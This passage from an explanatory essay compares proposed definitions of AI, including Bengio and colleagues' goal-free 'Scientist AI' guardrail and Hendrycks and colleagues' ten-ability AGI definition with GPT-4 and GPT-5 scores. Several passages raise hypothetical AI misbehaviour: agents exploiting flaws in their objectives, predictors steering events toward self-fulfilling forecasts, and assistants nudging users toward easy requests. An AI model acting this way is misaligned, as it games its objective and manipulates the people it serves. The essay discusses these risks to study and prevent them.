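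A proof of intractability covers a whole class of problems, including the hardest, but an engineer only needs a method that works on the problems that come up in practice. These often have structure that makes them easier to solve, like the structure that made Pearl's networks practical. "Decoy" is also a strange word for what trained networks can do, given their recent successes in mathematics, though van Rooij and Guest could answer that mathematics is only a small part of human thought.

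They don't want the fields to separate permanently. They would use AI as a source of concepts, models and proofs for cognitive scientists, who would propose a theory of some human ability and work out what it can explain with realistic resources, without trying to build the mind in question. This work is slow, and in a statement from Radboud University, van Rooij attributes the appeal of shortcuts partly to the pressure to write as many papers as possible.

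These objections conflict less than they seem to with the call by Voudouris and colleagues for cognitive scientists to work on alignment urgently, because the two groups are mostly discussing different activities. An experiment on how tired raters judge chatbots, for example, uses human participants and doesn't depend on the chatbot having a mind. The objections are much stronger against using Centaur as a theory of choice or replacing people in experiments. However, the point about weak theories does apply to alignment. A developer who corrects ratings for anchoring would be relying on an effect that psychologists still can't explain.

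### Machines that predict but have no goals

At their workshop, Voudouris and colleagues planned to discuss whether the field should move away from AI agents altogether. Yoshua Bengio, one of the pioneers of deep learning, and his co-authors think it should. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025), they argue that AI researchers have copied both understanding and the pursuit of goals from people, and that most of the danger comes from the pursuit of goals.

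They propose a "Scientist AI" with two parts. A world model produces theories that explain the data, and an inference machine uses those theories to answer questions with probabilities. People could use it for research, or as a guardrail for agents that others build anyway:

1. An agent proposes an action, such as deleting some old files.
2. The Scientist AI estimates the probability of harm, say a 3% chance that one file is the only copy of something important.
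3. If people have set the limit at 1%, the guardrail blocks the action.

Predictions can have effects too. A forecast that a candidate will win may help her win, and a system could come to favor self-fulfilling forecasts. Bengio and colleagues would therefore have the machine answer as if it didn't exist or couldn't influence events. They also expect the machine to become safer with more computing power, because its training has a single best solution, which is to give the correct probabilities. An agent, by contrast, gets better at exploiting flaws in its objective as its computing power grows.

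Part of this dispute is about the word "agent". Russell and Norvig count even a pocket calculator as one, so a predictor that aims at accuracy fits their definition. Bengio and colleagues use the word for a system that chooses its outputs for their effects on the world. Whether training for accuracy reliably avoids producing such a system is a factual question. The argument that it does depends on training reaching an ideal solution, and real training stops well short of that.

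A user can also turn a predictor into an agent. She could ask which plan is most likely to make her rich, carry it out, and ask again, or write a short program that does this for her. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), a later paper from Bengio's organisation LawZero, gives a formal argument that the predictor itself won't pursue goals, but grants that someone could still use it as part of a system that does.

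The guardrail still needs a definition of harm, and a list of harms can have gaps just as an objective can. Bengio and colleagues want the machine to explain human behaviour scientifically instead of imitating it, so it would produce psychological theories rather than receive them from psychologists. It could then predict very well what people will do, but Armstrong and Mindermann's problem would remain.

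### Human abilities as the yardstick

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) again uses people as the standard. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can match or exceed the range and skill of a well-educated adult. Its list of abilities comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, the basis of most modern intelligence tests. The paper has more than 30 authors, including Bengio and Kevin McGrew, a psychologist who helped develop the theory.

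Each of ten abilities is worth 10% of the total:

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
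| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

Each ability consists of narrower skills. In reasoning, GPT-5 earned full marks for deduction (2%), planning (1%) and understanding what other people know (2%). It earned 2% of a possible 4% for induction and nothing for adapting to unstated rules. Evaluators can test that last skill with the kind of card-sorting task that Centaur also had trouble with.

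Both models are now old, but the method matters more here than the scores. The total depends heavily on the weights. If knowledge, reading and mathematics counted for 20% each and the other seven abilities shared the remaining 40% equally, GPT-5 would score 74%. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that other weights could be reasonable, and that a total can mislead, because a system with 90% overall and no long-term memory would have a kind of amnesia. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) instead treats general intelligence as adequacy across all the abilities, so that strength in one doesn't fully make up for a severe weakness in another. One simple way to do that is to multiply the ten scores and take the tenth root, which would give GPT-5 a score of 0%.

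A more basic objection is that the categories may not fit machines. Psychologists found them by factor analysis, a statistical method that groups tests on which the same people tend to do well. The categories reflect how people differ from one another, and machines differ in other ways. GPT-4, for example, scored zero for hearing because it couldn't process sound at all, and hearing people don't differ from one another in any similar way. Hendrycks and colleagues cite studies in which many abilities of AI systems improved together as the computing power used in training increased. This suggests that the abilities share some common factor, but not that they divide into the same ten groups.

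The choice of abilities is open to dispute too. According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), McGrew listed 16 broad abilities, and Hendrycks and colleagues left out six that they regarded as physical or sensory, including smell, touch and bodily coordination. Mitchell would presumably object to measuring the mind without the body. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that the definition excludes acting on one's own initiative but doesn't say whether performing well when prompted is enough.

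Someone who accepts the rational-agent definition would object most to how Hendrycks and colleagues treat workarounds. They call it a "contortion" when a system makes up for its lack of long-term memory by rereading a huge document or searching a database. An engineer would ask whether the system does the job. Hendrycks and colleagues answer that rereading takes a lot of computation and fails when a task needs weeks of accumulated experience. If they are right, the weakness should also appear when systems are tested on results, provided the tasks are long enough.

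### What each proposal would change

| | What researchers would measure | What they would build |
|---|---|---|
| Rational-agent definition | Expected score on an objective | Agents that maximise it |
| Zhi-Xuan and colleagues | Compliance with standards that people have agreed for a role | Tools and assistants with limited scope |
| Mitchell | Use of common sense in new situations | Systems with the basic knowledge of a young child |
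| Dignum | Effects on communities and on who holds power | Systems together with the institutions around them |
| Dietrich and colleagues | Performance of people and machines together | Machines that know when to ask for help |
| Van Rooij and Guest | How much of a human ability a theory explains | Models for understanding, not artificial minds |
| Bengio and colleagues | Accuracy of probabilities and explanations | Predictors without goals |
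| Hendrycks and colleagues | Ten human abilities | Any design that passes |

Several of these definitions don't compete with the rational-agent definition. Hendrycks and colleagues define a level of ability, not a field, and a rational agent could reach that level or fall short of it. Van Rooij and Guest use "artificial intelligence" for a branch of cognitive science, while Russell and Norvig use it for a branch of engineering. If the two activities had different names, both could continue, and the only remaining dispute would be whether psychologists should use the engineers' products as theories or as substitutes for people.

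Dignum, like Dietrich and colleagues, disagrees with the mainstream about what AI should be for. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also disagree, saying that people should negotiate a machine's standards instead of having the machine add up their preferences. This disagreement is about values rather than words or facts. Experiments can show what each policy leads to, but people still have to decide which results they want.

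The remaining disagreements are about facts, and researchers could test some of them now. They could train one assistant to add up its points across requests and another with gaps between sequences of requests, and count how often each steers its users towards easy requests. They could give a predictor chances to make its own forecasts come true and see whether it takes them more often as training continues. They could also run the same battery of tests on several hundred models and check whether the scores fall into the ten groups that psychologists found in people.
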